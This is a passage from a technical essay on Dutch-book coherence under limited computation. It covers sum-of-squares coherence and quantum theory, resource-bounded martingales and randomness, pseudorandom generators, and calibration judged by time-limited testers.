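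For instance, an agent who thinks a coin is fair might accept a gamble that wins 1.5 on heads and loses 1 on tails. If it also accepted a second gamble that loses 2 on heads and wins 0.5 on tails, it would have to accept the sum, which loses 0.5 either way.

In this framework, checking coherence means deciding whether a certain function is ever negative. When the payoffs are polynomials in several variables, this problem is NP-hard in general. Benavoli and colleagues therefore change the starting rule so that the agent has to accept a gamble only if a quick test proves it can never lose. One such test is whether the payoff can be written as a sum of squares. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² equals (x − y)² + y², so it can't be negative. The agent counts as coherent if its commitments never lead it to a gamble that the test can prove is a sure loss.

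Some polynomials are never negative and still fail the test. One, a version of an example due to Motzkin, is

x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − x²y² + 1.

The average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, x²y². These three terms therefore add up to at least 3x²y², so the whole expression is never negative. But it is not a sum of squares. In any sum of squares with these highest powers and no others, the x²y² term could come only from squaring multiples of xy, so its coefficient could not be negative.

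Benavoli and colleagues construct an agent that accepts a gamble paying x²y² − x⁴y² − x²y⁴ − 1, which loses money in every state. The agent expects x²y² to average 66, and x⁴y² and x²y⁴ to average 17 each, so it values the gamble at 66 − 17 − 17 − 1 = 31. No probability distribution has these averages, because the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means requires 17 + 17 + 1 to be at least three times 66. An exploiter who knows this inequality has a Dutch book consisting of one bet, but an exploiter restricted to sums of squares of this degree cannot prove that the bet wins.

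Allowing higher powers makes the exploiter stronger. Multiplying the polynomial by (x² + y²)², which is also never negative, gives a sum of squares. Sum-of-squares proofs thus form their own hierarchy, in which each higher degree lets the exploiter find more losing gambles but takes longer to search.

Benavoli and colleagues argue that quantum theory is a theory of this kind. In their model, the state of a particle is a list of complex numbers, and each gamble on a measurement has a matrix that determines its payoff. For one particle, a gamble can never lose if and only if its matrix is positive semidefinite, which a computer can check quickly. For two or more particles, each with a definite state of its own, a gamble that passes this test still can't lose, but some gambles that fail it can't lose either. Deciding whether a gamble can lose in this case is NP-hard.

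If the agent only has to accept gambles that pass the matrix test, density matrices describe its coherent beliefs, some of which no probability distribution over the particles' states can describe. Quantum theory uses density matrices to represent physical systems. The agent's expected payoffs also follow Born's rule, the formula quantum theory uses to predict the results of measurements.

Some density matrices correspond to ordinary probability distributions over separate states for the particles. Those that do not are the entangled states. The usual test for entanglement sends two photons in opposite directions, each towards a polarizer with two possible settings. If each photon has a state of its own, it has an average result between −1 and 1 for each setting. Call these a₁ and a₂ for one photon, and b₁ and b₂ for the other. Then

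a₁b₁ − a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₂b₂ = a₁(b₁ − b₂) + a₂(b₁ + b₂),

which can never be more than 2. For a suitable entangled pair, quantum theory predicts 2√2, or about 2.83. A gamble that pays this quantity minus 2.1 would lose at least 0.1 in every classical state, but an agent who believes quantum theory values it at about 0.73 and accepts.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that if an agent accepts a gamble that always loses, but has no proof that it does, then its beliefs fit no ordinary probability distribution, only distributions with some negative "probabilities". For one entangled state, they calculate an example with nine components, whose weights range from −0.892 to 0.746 and add up to 1. They conclude that the paradoxes of quantum theory come from comparing a theory that includes limits on computation with a classical one that does not.

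This conclusion is open to doubt, because an exploiter who sold that gamble to the quantum agent would lose money. Experiments have repeatedly measured averages above 2. In the example of the unfinished multiplication, the exploiter who computes more is right about the world, whereas the classical exploiter here has a wrong list of possible states, which more computing would not correct.

Polynomial time also doesn't single out quantum theory. Benavoli and colleagues point out that another efficient test, which allows squares of a wider kind of polynomial, accepts more gambles than the matrix test. They leave open why nature would follow the stricter test. Their main example of entanglement is a gamble on two particles that never pays the agent anything, yet an agent whose beliefs are described by an entangled state values it at 1. A short calculation shows that the agent's loss is a sum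 of four squares of the wider kind, so a lack of computing power can't explain why the agent accepts the gamble. NP-hardness also concerns how the difficulty of a task grows with its size, and a gamble on two particles is a single small instance.

They also show in *Bernstein's socks and polynomial-time provable coherence* (2019) that the effect does not need quantum physics. The paper uses polynomials and a test that a linear program can carry out. It describes two ordinary coins that always land the same way up, although no classical common cause can explain the match.

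A smaller case shows how such beliefs arise. Let θ be the unknown chance of heads for each of the two coins and φ the chance of tails, with θ + φ = 1, and let the test accept a polynomial only if none of its coefficients is negative. The square (θ − φ)² = θ² − 2θφ + φ² is never negative, but it fails the test. An agent may therefore expect θ² and φ² to average 0 and θφ to average ½, which gives the square an impossible average of −1. The same numbers make sense for an urn with one ball marked "heads" and one marked "tails". Two draws without replacement never match, so the chances of two heads and of two tails are both 0. As with the photons, the agent looks incoherent only to someone who assumes a particular list of states, in this case one where every toss has the same fixed chances.

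In a summary on the website of the Society for Imprecise Probabilities, the researchers report that they have since also derived the quantum axiom for indistinguishable particles by adding the assumption that the order of the particles makes no difference.

### Small losses to everyone and no losses to the weak

Approximate coherence relaxes the classical standard differently, by leaving the exploiter's power unlimited and requiring only that the guaranteed profit be small. In 2002, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proposed measuring incoherence by guaranteed loss relative to the stakes, and De Bona and Finger showed in 2015 that such measures coincide with measures of distance from coherence. Staffel has developed the philosophy of approximate coherence, including in a 2017 paper with De Bona on why an agent that can't be coherent should still try to come close.

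An agent is approximately coherent if its only fault is that its prices for a claim and its negation add up to 1.002. Any exploiter that can add two numbers can take 0.001 per unit of stake from it, and none can take more. An agent can be safe from every exploiter at a high level of the ladder and still lose heavily to one with unlimited computation.

Suppose somebody will divide a large network of friends into two teams. For each pair of friends, the agent prices the claim "these two will be on different teams" at 1. If the network has no closed loop of k or fewer friendships, any k of these claims can be true together, so an exploiter at level k cannot guarantee a profit. But mathematicians know how to build such networks so that no division separates much more than half of the pairs of friends. An exploiter who sells the agent every claim on one of these networks is guaranteed a profit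 of more than 0.4 per share.

If no exploiter can guarantee more than a small profit, then no weak exploiter can either. But holding weak exploiters to a small profit, or even to none, puts no useful limit on what a strong one can take. Suppose an agent prices a statement at 1, then prices twenty further statements, each a consequence of the one before and priced 0.01 lower. An exploiter who recognizes only single steps can sell one statement and buy the next, for a guaranteed profit of 0.005 per unit of stake. An exploiter who sees that the last statement follows from the first can sell the first at 1 and buy the last at 0.80, for a guaranteed profit of 0.1 per unit of stake.

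Partial repairs make an agent's prices more accurate regardless of who is betting, even if the agent can't compute fully coherent prices. Extending a 2009 result by Predd and colleagues, Dragonevskiy shows that if an agent's prices fail at some level, moving them to the nearest prices that pass reduces their total squared error in every possible world. In the example of the rain and the match, the nearest prices that pass at level 3 are ⅔ for each claim instead of 0.9. The error falls from 0.83 to 0.67 if two of the claims are true, and from 1.63 to 1.00 if only one is.

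Approximate coherence is no easier to verify than exact coherence. An agent that prices every clause of a formula at 1 is coherent only if the formula is satisfiable. Johan Håstad proved in the late 1990s that, when each clause contains three basic claims, it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which barely more than seven eighths of the clauses can be true together. If the formula is of the second kind, an exploiter who sells the agent a share in every clause is sure to gain nearly 0.125 per share. So unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can reliably tell an agent with no Dutch book against it from one that is certain to lose almost an eighth of what is staked.

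## Martingales with limited computing time and the definition of randomness

The simplest endless stream of claims is an infinite sequence of bits, where the agent prices "the next bit is a one" at 1/2 every time. Mathematicians have studied this case for a century because it offers a definition of randomness, under which a sequence is random if nobody can grow rich by betting on it at even odds. The definition has to state which bettors are allowed. If every strategy were allowed, no sequence would count as random, because for each sequence some strategy happens to bet all its money on the correct bit every time.

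### From gambling systems to martingales

In 1919 Richard von Mises proposed building probability theory on sequences that allow no successful gambling system. His gambler could use earlier results to choose which tosses to bet on, but could not vary the stake. In a random sequence, heads had to have the same long-run frequency among the tosses chosen by any acceptable rule as in the whole sequence. Von Mises never settled which rules were acceptable. Abraham Wald later proved that for any countable list of rules (one that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), some sequences meet this condition for every rule on the list. The rules that computer programs can follow form such a list.

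In 1939 Jean Ville found a flaw in defining randomness by a list of rules. By Ville's theorem, as *Randomness* (2015) states it, for any countable list of rules some sequence passes them all although its ones never fall behind its zeros. With a fair coin, the lead would keep switching between ones and zeros. A gambler who can vary the stake can exploit such a sequence. Whenever the two counts are level, the next bit must be a one, so the gambler can safely stake everything and double the money. If the counts are level only finitely many times, the ones may keep returning to some smallest lead, where the same bet works. Otherwise their lead grows without limit, and a gambler who bets £1 on a one every time grows rich.

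Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen (2009), in *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, credit Ville with inventing martingales to improve on von Mises's definition. A martingale is a betting strategy described by the capital, d(w), that the gambler holds after seeing each finite string of bits w. Capital can never be negative, and the bets must be fair:

d(w) = (d(w0) + d(w1))/2,

where w0 is the string w followed by a zero and w1 is w followed by a one. For example, a gambler with £8 who stakes £2 on a one will have either £10 or £6, and the average is £8. The martingale succeeds on a sequence if its capital eventually passes every bound, even if it falls back in between.

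If the tosses are fair, the chance of ever multiplying one's money by c is at most 1/c. A gambler who turns £1 into £1,000 has therefore either been lucky, with a chance of at most 1 in 1,000, or found something wrong with the coin. The chance of unlimited gain is zero, so for any countable class of martingales, no martingale in the class makes an unlimited gain on almost every sequence of tosses.

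Suppose a source produces zeros and ones equally often, but each bit has a 3/4 chance of repeating the previous bit. A gambler who always stakes the same fraction on a one slowly loses money. A gambler who can remember one bit does much better by staking half the current capital on a repeat. The capital grows by half after each repeat and halves after each change. The table shows a short run starting from £1, with no bet on the first bit.

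| Bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (£) | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.53 | 3.80 | 1.90 | 2.85 |

After 100 bets with 75 repeats, the capital is 1.5⁷⁵ × 0.5²⁵, or about £480,000. The size of the stake matters as well as the direction of the bet. A gambler who bet 90 percent of their capital on a repeat each time would be right just as often but lose almost all of it.

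### Which strategies count

Per Martin-Löf proposed in 1966 that a sequence is random if it passes every statistical test that a program can, in a precise sense, carry out. Claus-Peter Schnorr then proved that these are exactly the sequences on which no "lower semicomputable" martingale succeeds. A martingale is lower semicomputable if a program can produce ever better underestimates of its capital. *How far is Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness?* (Petrović, 2026) recounts that Schnorr objected to using such martingales because the gambler never learns how close the current estimate is. His alternative, computable randomness, allows only martingales whose capital a program can compute. According to *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009), Schnorr had not read Ville's book and learned about martingales from other sources.

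In the 1990s Jack Lutz limited the time and memory that a martingale could use. He wanted to compare the sizes of classes of computational problems, and *The Quantitative Structure of Exponential Time* surveys this work. Ordinary probability cannot distinguish these sizes, because there are only countably many programs, so every class of computable sequences has probability zero. Lutz called a class small if a single martingale within the time limit succeeds on every sequence in it.

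A martingale runs in time nᵏ if some program, given any string of n bits, computes the martingale's capital within nᵏ steps. A sequence is nᵏ-random if no such martingale succeeds on it. Ambos-Spies, Terwijn and Zheng (1994) introduced nᵏ-randomness in *Resource bounded randomness and weakly complete problems*. A sequence is polynomial-time random if it is nᵏ-random for every k.

Other limits on the bettor also change which sequences are random. Buss, Cenzer and Remmel (2014), in *Sub-computable bounded randomness*, require a winning bettor to have a function, computable within the same limits, that gives a point by which the capital will have reached each power of two. This makes winning harder, so some sequences count as random even though their frequency of ones does not converge to one half. Barmpalias, Lewis-Pye and Teutsch (2018), in *Lower bounds on the redundancy in computations from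 random oracles*, require bets to be whole multiples of a smallest unit, which may shrink over time. For Schnorr's semicomputable strategies, a unit of about 1/n² at the nth bit still lets the bettor succeed on all the same sequences. With a unit of about 1/n, there are sequences on which an unrestricted bettor succeeds and a restricted one does not.

### Building a sequence that defeats every fast bettor

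A program can construct an nᵏ-random sequence by combining all the fast bettors into one and then always choosing the bit that leaves the combined bettor with less capital. *Resource bounded Kučera–Gács Theorems* (Nandakumar, S and Tiwari, 2026) describes how to combine the bettors, using a method that goes back to Ambos-Spies, Neis and Terwijn.

1. List all programs as M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and give program i a share 2⁻ⁱ of a starting capital of £1.
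2. Let program i begin betting only at bit 2ⁱ. At bit n, only about log₂ n programs are then active.
3. If a program takes more than nᵏ steps or breaks the fairness equation, freeze its share for good. This is necessary because nobody can tell in advance which programs are valid martingales.
4. Add up the shares. The total is itself a martingale, and computing it takes about nᵏ × n × log n steps.
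5. At each point, work out the total after a zero and after a one, and choose the bit that gives the lower total.

The average of the two possible totals is the current total, so the lower one cannot exceed it. The total therefore never rises above £1. No single nᵏ-time martingale can succeed, because its share would then eventually be worth more than £1, however small that share was at the start.

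One can follow the construction by hand with only two bettors, who start with £1 each. The first always bets half its money that the next bit will be 1. The second sits out the first bit, then always bets half its money that the next bit will repeat the last. The construction produces 0, 1, 0, 0, and their combined money falls from £2 to £1.50, £1.25, £0.63 and £0.56. The first bettor wins on the second bit and the second bettor wins on the fourth, but each time the other loses more.

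Computing the first n bits of this construction takes about nᵏ⁺² × log n steps, so a bettor with nᵏ⁺³ steps can compute each bit before betting and double its money every time. After 100 bits, £1 has become about £10³⁰. An agent that prices every bit at 1/2 loses everything to this bettor, although it can lose only a limited amount to any bettor in the first class. Since the construction works for every k, no fixed polynomial time limit is enough to beat every computable sequence.

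An agent with appreciably less time than nᵏ could not have found much better prices. Suppose the product of its prices for the bits that occurred, divided by (1/2)ⁿ, grew without limit. This ratio satisfies the fairness equation, so it would be a fast martingale that succeeds on these bits, and no such martingale exists.

A single sequence can also defeat the bettors for all k. No polynomial-time martingale succeeds on every sequence where some polynomial-time martingale succeeds, so a bettor that combines them all needs slightly more than polynomial time. Nies and Stephan (2018), in *Closure of resource-bounded randomness notions under polynomial time permutations*, note that every time limit that outgrows all polynomials, such as n to the power log n, is enough to compute some polynomial-time random sequence.

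Nandakumar and colleagues prove that any infinite sequence X can be encoded in some polynomial-time random sequence R, and that a program can recover X from R in slightly more than polynomial time. They use X to choose among continuations on which the combined bettor gains very little, instead of always choosing the losing bit. At stage i, the next i bits of X determine a block of R. Among all possible blocks, at least one in 1 + i² raises the bettor's capital by a factor of less than 1 + 1/i². At stage 10, a block of 17 bits has 131,072 possible values, and at least 1,298 of them keep the gain that small, which is more than the 1,024 needed to encode 10 bits. The product of these factors over all stages is less than 3.7, so the bettor never grows rich. The first n bits of X need only slightly more than n bits of R.

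### Pseudorandom generators

In the sequences built so far, producing the bits takes more computing time than the bettors have. Cryptography needs bits that are quick to produce but still hard to predict. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. A 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine checking a billion of them a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. If the generator is good, a bettor without the seed has no feasible way to do noticeably better than chance.

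An exploiter that can search every seed is certain to profit eventually. It divides £1 equally among the 2¹²⁸ seeds and bets each seed's entire share on the next bit that seed would produce. The shares on wrong seeds are soon lost, but the share on the right one doubles with every bit, so after n bits the exploiter has at least 2ⁿ⁻¹²⁸ pounds. By bit 129 it has at least doubled its money, whichever seed was used. From about then on, it usually has one seed left and wins nearly every bet. This is a Dutch book against an agent that knows the generator and prices each bit at 1/2, since the only possible worlds are the outputs of the seeds.

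Polynomial time is too coarse to describe this example. Since 2¹²⁸ does not grow with the length of the output, the search formally takes constant time, and a bettor with the right seed written into its program needs no search. Cryptographers therefore let the seed's length grow and choose the seed at random after fixing the bettor. They require the bettor's advantage over chance to shrink faster than one over any polynomial in the seed's length.

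Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that being unpredictable in this sense is equivalent to being indistinguishable from true randomness. One direction is easy, because if a program could guess the next bit more than half the time, checking its guesses would distinguish the generator's output from fair tosses.

For the other direction, suppose a test's probability of accepting is 0.1 higher for the generator's m-bit outputs than for truly random strings. If we replace the bits of a random string one at a time, from the left, with bits from the generator, the acceptance probability rises by 0.1 over the m replacements, so some single replacement raises it by at least 0.1/m. To predict the bit at that position, a bettor keeps the earlier bits from the generator, fills the rest of the string with random bits and runs the test. If the test accepts, the bettor guesses the random bit it put in that position;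 otherwise it guesses the opposite. This guess is right with probability at least 1/2 + 0.1/m. With a million bits the edge is one in ten million, which is tiny but still noticeable by the cryptographic standard.

Yao's equivalence does not show that good generators exist. They exist if and only if one-way functions do, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical inputs. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Their existence would imply that P differs from NP, but P might differ from NP even if there are no one-way functions, because NP-hardness concerns only the worst inputs.

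If one-way functions exist, a sequence can be highly regular and still give fast bettors very little. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) proves this for single infinite sequences. For example, a fast program could rebuild arbitrarily long beginnings of some sequence from descriptions about 2 percent as long, yet no polynomial-time bettor could double its money on that sequence more often than about once every 50 bits in the long run. A bettor with unlimited time could come close to doubling its money on every bit at those lengths.

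### Bettors who choose the order

Suppose three bits always contain an even number of ones. A bettor who knows this can look at any two without betting and then stake everything on the third. The definition of Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness allows such bettors. They have no time limit but must follow a program, and they may choose which bit to look at next based on the bits they have already seen.

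Liu and Meng (2026) settled a long-standing question by proving, in *Separating Kolmogorov–Loveland randomness from Martin-Löf randomness*, that such bettors cannot beat every sequence that fails one of Martin-Löf's tests. They hide infinitely many sets of parity rules, like the one about the three bits, in an otherwise random sequence. A statistical test can check the bits afterwards against a great many candidate rules, but a bettor has to identify the right rule while at least one of its bits is still unread. Liu and Meng hide the rules well enough that, on almost every sequence of this kind, every such bettor's capital stays bounded.

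*Base dependence and lowness for Kolmogorov-Loveland randomness* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) uses the same method to show how much a small restriction on the bettor can matter. Some numbers are Kolmogorov-Loveland random when written in base 4 but not in binary. Each base-4 digit stands for two bits, so a bettor in base 4 has to look at both together, while a bettor in binary can read far ahead in one half of the bits before betting on the other half. According to Kjos-Hanssen, the proof has been checked in the proof assistant Lean. Polynomial-time randomness, which is defined using bettors who take the bits in order, does not depend on the base.

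With a time limit, the order of the bits also matters because a bettor's time grows with the number of bits seen, so moving an early bit to a much later position gives the bettor longer to compute it. Nies and Stephan show that a rearrangement that delays bits enough can turn a polynomial-time random sequence into one that a fast bettor beats. A computably random sequence, by contrast, stays computably random under every rearrangement that a program can carry out.

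Even without long delays, a rearrangement might help a bettor by supplying random bits before it needs them. Nies and Stephan alternate highly random bits with bits that a fast program can compute only by using coin flips. In the original order, the bettor has seen too few random bits to compute the next of these bits. If a long block of random bits comes first, the bettor can use it in place of coin flips and predict the next computed bit. This construction assumes that coin flips speed up some computations enormously, which most computer scientists doubt. If everything computable with polynomial memory were also computable in polynomial time, rearrangements without long delays would make no difference.

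In *A Generalization of Resource-Bounded Measure*, Buhrman and colleagues let time-limited bettors choose the order of their bets, under rules that stop them from putting off a bet to gain time. They found that this freedom adds nothing for the exponential-time classes Lutz studied if strong enough pseudorandom generators exist. In *Polynomial-Time Random Oracles and Separating Complexity Classes*, Hitchcock, Sekoni and Shafei (2018) list as open the general question of whether it adds anything, and show why the question is hard. They consider the sequences that would make P equal NP for programs able to look up any bit of the sequence in one step. A polynomial-time bettor who chooses the order can beat all of these sequences by imitating such a program and reading the bits it looks up. Settling whether a single polynomial-time bettor could also beat them all in order would be a major advance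 either way. If one could, exponential time would be strictly more powerful than polynomial time with coin flips, and if none could, polynomial memory would be strictly more powerful than polynomial time.

### Two sequences at once

Let A and B be two infinite sequences, and interleave them as A₀B₀A₁B₁ and so on. In 1987 Michiel van Lambalgen proved that the interleaved sequence is Martin-Löf random exactly when B is random and A is random even to a bettor who can look up any bit of B. It follows that if both sequences are random and B doesn't help in betting on A, then A doesn't help in betting on B.

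This symmetry fails for bettors with limited time. Chakraborty, Nandakumar and Shukla (2018), in *On Resource-bounded versions of the van Lambalgen theorem*, construct random sequences A and B where looking up B helps someone bet on A, but looking up A does not help someone bet on B. They also construct pairs where B is random, and A is random even to a bettor who can look up B, but the sequence formed by interleaving them is not random. Neither construction relies on an unproved assumption.

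One-way functions suggest how the second kind of pair could arise. If each bit of B is easy to compute from the bits of A so far, a bettor on the interleaved sequence can win on every bit of B. A bettor on A who can consult only B must invert the computation, which may take too long. Without a time limit, that bettor could search for a sequence A that produces B.

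## Calibration judged by testers with limited computing time

A forecaster who quotes a different price every day is harder to judge than one who prices every bit at 1/2, because one day's weather is little evidence of whether a forecast of 0.7 was good. Calibration compares groups of forecasts with their outcomes. A forecaster is calibrated if about a fraction p of the claims given credence p turn out true. The table sorts 20 days of rain forecasts by price.

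| Forecast | Days | Wet days | Frequency of rain | Seller's average profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The forecasts of 0.2 are calibrated, but the forecasts of 0.7 are not. An exploiter who sells one share in rain on each of the ten days priced at 0.7 collects £7 and pays out £5, an average profit of 20 pence a share.

If the pattern continues, the exploiter can grow rich at limited risk by staking a suitable fraction of its money on each such sale, as with the coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. An exploiter who doesn't know whether the forecasts are too high or too low can put half its money into a strategy that sells and half into one that buys. These strategies are martingales, with the forecaster's prices in place of even odds.

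In *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, Vovk and Shafer (2005) treat every statistical test as a betting strategy. The forecaster passes if the strategy does not make its user infinitely rich. They test calibration with four bettors, each of whom bets only when the price falls in one quarter of the range from 0 to 1.

### What the bettor may take into account

Suppose it had rained on four of the ten days priced at 0.2. The average forecast and the overall frequency of rain would then both be 0.45. A bettor who has to make the same trade every day would break even, but one who can see the price first would sell at 0.7, buy at 0.2 and make 20 pence a share on average. Kato (2026) makes the general point in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* that the information a bettor's stakes may depend on determines which kind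 of calibration the bettor tests.

A bettor can also use the calendar, the earlier outcomes and the earlier forecasts. A selection rule uses such information to decide, before the outcome, whether a day counts. Examples are "odd-numbered days" and "days after two wet ones". Philip Dawid, who developed this theory in the 1980s, asked for forecasts to be calibrated on the selected days too. Each rule defines two bettors, a buyer and a seller, who trade only on the days it selects, so a class of selection rules defines a class of exploiters.

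If the class of selection rules is rich enough, forecasters who pass all its tests can disagree very little. Dawid (1985), in *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, proved that any two sequences of forecasts that both meet his criterion must agree in the long run. To see why, suppose one forecaster's price exceeds another's by at least 0.1 on infinitely many days. The frequency of rain on those days cannot match both prices, so at least one forecaster fails the test that selects them. But selecting those days requires computing both forecasts. If no rule in the class has time to do that, both forecasters may pass while quoting different prices.

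Calibration and coherence are separate requirements. An agent who prices rain at 0.9 and dry weather at 0.1 every day is coherent, but badly calibrated if half the days are wet. Kato gives an example of an agent who is calibrated but incoherent. In the same climate, this agent prices rain at 1 on wet days and 0 on dry days, and prices dry weather at 0.5 every day. Each set of prices is calibrated, but the two prices for a day add up to 0.5 or 1.5, so an exploiter can make a Dutch book every day.

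### Weather chosen by an adversary

Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent forecaster assigns probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. Oakes (1985) showed that every forecasting method is nevertheless miscalibrated on some sequences.

The proof uses an adversary who controls the weather and can see or compute each forecast. The adversary makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and keeps it dry otherwise, so the forecasts cannot be calibrated on both kinds of day.

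An exploiter that works with the adversary can double its money daily. If the price is 0.4 and the exploiter has £6, it buys ten shares for £4 and collects £10, leaving it with £12. If the adversary had broken their agreement, the exploiter would have lost only £4. Vovk and Shafer trace this argument to Hilary Putnam in 1963.

The adversary only has to run the forecaster's program and compare the result with 0.5. So for any deterministic forecaster with a time limit, an adversary with slightly more time can produce a sequence on which the forecaster fails. The earlier construction of a sequence that defeats every fast bettor used the same method with the roles exchanged.

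### Random and blurred prices

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster can bring its forecasts as close as it likes to the observed frequencies, even against an adversary who chooses the weather, if it can pick each forecast at random and the adversary must choose without seeing the pick.

Suppose an exploiter buys one share at any price below 0.5 and sells one at any price of 0.5 or above. If the adversary can predict the price, this exploiter makes at least 50 pence a day. If the forecaster instead tosses a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51, the exploiter is equally likely to gain 51 pence or lose 49, whether or not it rains. The exploiter then gains an average of a penny a day, whatever the adversary does.

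Vovk and Shafer extend this to every betting strategy whose user announces in advance how many shares it would trade at each price. If the adversary had to reveal a chance of rain first, the forecaster could quote that chance as its price, and every bet would have an average profit of zero. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the forecaster can do nearly as well by choosing its price at random from a fine enough grid, even if it has to reveal the probability of each price first.

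The grid has to become finer over time, because even a penny a day eventually adds up to any sum. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, considered forecasters whose possible prices are always at least a fixed distance Δ apart. An adversary can choose outcomes that bring such a forecaster's calibration error back to Δ/4 or more again and again.

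Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, show that the forecaster needs no randomness if the exploiter's stakes vary continuously with the price. The exploiter in the coin example jumped from buying to selling at 0.5. Suppose it instead reduces its purchases smoothly between 0.49 and 0.51 until it is selling. At some price in between, it trades nothing, and the forecaster quotes that price. If the exploiter would buy at every price, the forecaster quotes 1, and if it would sell at every price, the forecaster quotes 0. The exploiter can't gain in any of these cases. (Logical induction also relies on continuous strategies.)

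Against such a forecaster, Oakes's adversary pushes the prices towards 0.5 and makes it rain whenever they fall slightly below 0.5. The forecasts still fail the original definition of calibration, but no observer who reads prices to a limited number of decimal places can keep detecting this indefinitely.

One simple version of the calculation takes a candidate price and adds up the forecaster's past errors, giving most weight to those made at similar prices. It then repeatedly halves the range of prices to find one where these errors cancel. Vovk and colleagues ran it on 1,000 simulated coin tosses, then 1,000 zeros, then 1,000 ones. Its forecasts fell fairly quickly during the zeros and rose during the ones, slowing around 0.5.

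Both defenses require the forecaster to work out what the exploiter would do at several prices, so the forecaster generally needs more computing time than the exploiter. They also work whatever the weather turns out to be, so passing a calibration test is no evidence that the forecaster knows any meteorology. Vovk and Shafer suggest that such prices might be better called descriptions of the past than predictions of the future.

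### Tests that demand hard computations

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that a forecaster who knows nothing about what will happen can pass any test that meets two conditions. The test must give its verdict after finitely many days, and it must have a high probability of passing anyone who knows the true probabilities. For every such test, some randomized forecaster passes with high probability on every sequence of outcomes.

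Sandroni's forecaster has unlimited computing time. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra 2009) shows that this matters by constructing a quick test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by solving hard problems. An earlier version (Fortnow and Vohra 2006) also proves that for any time limit on forecasters, a test with somewhat more time can fail all of them on a particular sequence of outcomes. Each forecaster within the limit eventually gives that sequence a tiny probability, and if the sequence occurs, the test fails anyone who did so.

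Their factoring test does not need more time than the forecaster. It reads the outcomes as a number followed by a proposed list of its prime factors. For example, the first bits might encode 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 and the rest 761,838,257,287 and 193,707,721. If the list is wrong, the forecaster passes. If it is right, the test fails a forecaster who, after seeing the number, gave the correct list a probability below a threshold such as 1 percent.

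Someone who knows the true probabilities fails at most 1 percent of the time, because they fail only when something happens to which they correctly gave less than a 1 percent chance. But a forecaster who passes on every sequence must give the right factors of every number at least a 1 percent chance. Anyone could then factor a number by drawing bits at random according to the forecasts, which would produce the factors within about 100 tries on average. Checking each try takes only multiplication and a test for primes. A bettor who wanted to exploit the forecasts day by day would have to find the factors in advance.

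The test works only if no polynomial-time method can factor large numbers. Proving this would also prove that P differs from NP, which was still an open problem in November 2026, so the assumption remains unproved. It is false for quantum computers, because Shor's algorithm factors in polynomial time on them. A polynomial-time method for ordinary computers would also make the test fail, but it would not settle whether P equals NP.

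A second test by Fortnow and Vohra relies on a safer assumption, that polynomial time with coin flips is not enough to solve every problem solvable with polynomial memory. If it were enough, it would also be enough for every problem in NP, which would nearly settle P versus NP. The test's outcomes encode a conversation in which a questioner with little computing time asks random questions and a respondent with unlimited computing power proves a claim to it. Every problem solvable with polynomial memory has such a conversation. An ignorant forecaster who passes the test must give the convincing replies enough probability for someone to find them, and so can solve all of these problems.

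Fortnow and Vohra's proofs do not fully support their conclusion that Sandroni's theorem has little relevance to testing practical forecasters. Rainfall records do not contain lists of prime factors, so every weather forecaster, informed or not, would pass the factoring test. For tests of ordinary calibration, the defensive method is quick enough to use.

Calibration takes a lot of computation when there are many possible outcomes. Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, study a weak form in which each forecast counts partly towards several nearby points on a grid. They use it to solve a two-player game. The forecaster predicts both players' next moves, and each player chooses a nearly best reply to the forecast of the other's move. If the forecasts are calibrated, they match what the players do on average, so each player is replying well to the other's actual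 behavior. Their play then gives an approximate Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain much by changing strategy alone.

A calibration method whose total running time was polynomial in the number of outcomes and the precision would therefore give a randomized polynomial-time algorithm for finding these equilibria. Hazan and Kakade write that this is widely believed to be impossible in general. Nobody has proved it, and as with the hardness of factoring, a proof would also show that P does not equal NP. The result does not apply to forecasts of rain or no rain, because the difficulty comes from the growing number of outcomes.

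### Predictions that efficient tests cannot refute

A forecaster can aim to pass a stated class of efficient tests rather than every test. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, consider a program that gives each person a probability of some outcome, such as surviving for five years after a diagnosis. A tester receives a patient's file with either the real outcome or one simulated by a coin toss weighted by the program's prediction. The predictions are outcome indistinguishable if, for every test in the class, the probabilities of accepting real and simulated outcomes differ by at most a small ε.

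Each test can be turned into a betting strategy. The bettor buys a share in a patient's survival if the test would accept the patient's file only with "survived" attached, sells one if the test would accept it only with "died" attached, and otherwise does nothing. The bettor's average profit per patient equals the test's probability of accepting real outcomes minus its probability of accepting simulated ones. So outcome indistinguishability means that no bettor derived from a test in the class can average more than ε in profit per patient.

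Dwork and colleagues describe four levels of access for a medical board auditing the program. At the first and lowest level, the board sees only files and outcomes, like a bettor who has to choose a side before seeing the price. At the second, it also sees the prediction for each patient in the sample. At the third, it can ask for predictions about any other patient, and at the fourth, it can read the program's code.

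The second level is essentially equivalent to multicalibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated within every group in a large collection. Suppose a program gives everyone in two equally large groups a 30 percent chance, when the true frequencies are 20 and 40 percent. The program is calibrated overall but not within either group, and a bettor who can tell the groups apart makes 10 pence a share on average. Groups in the collection can overlap, and their definitions can be as complicated as the testers have time to compute.

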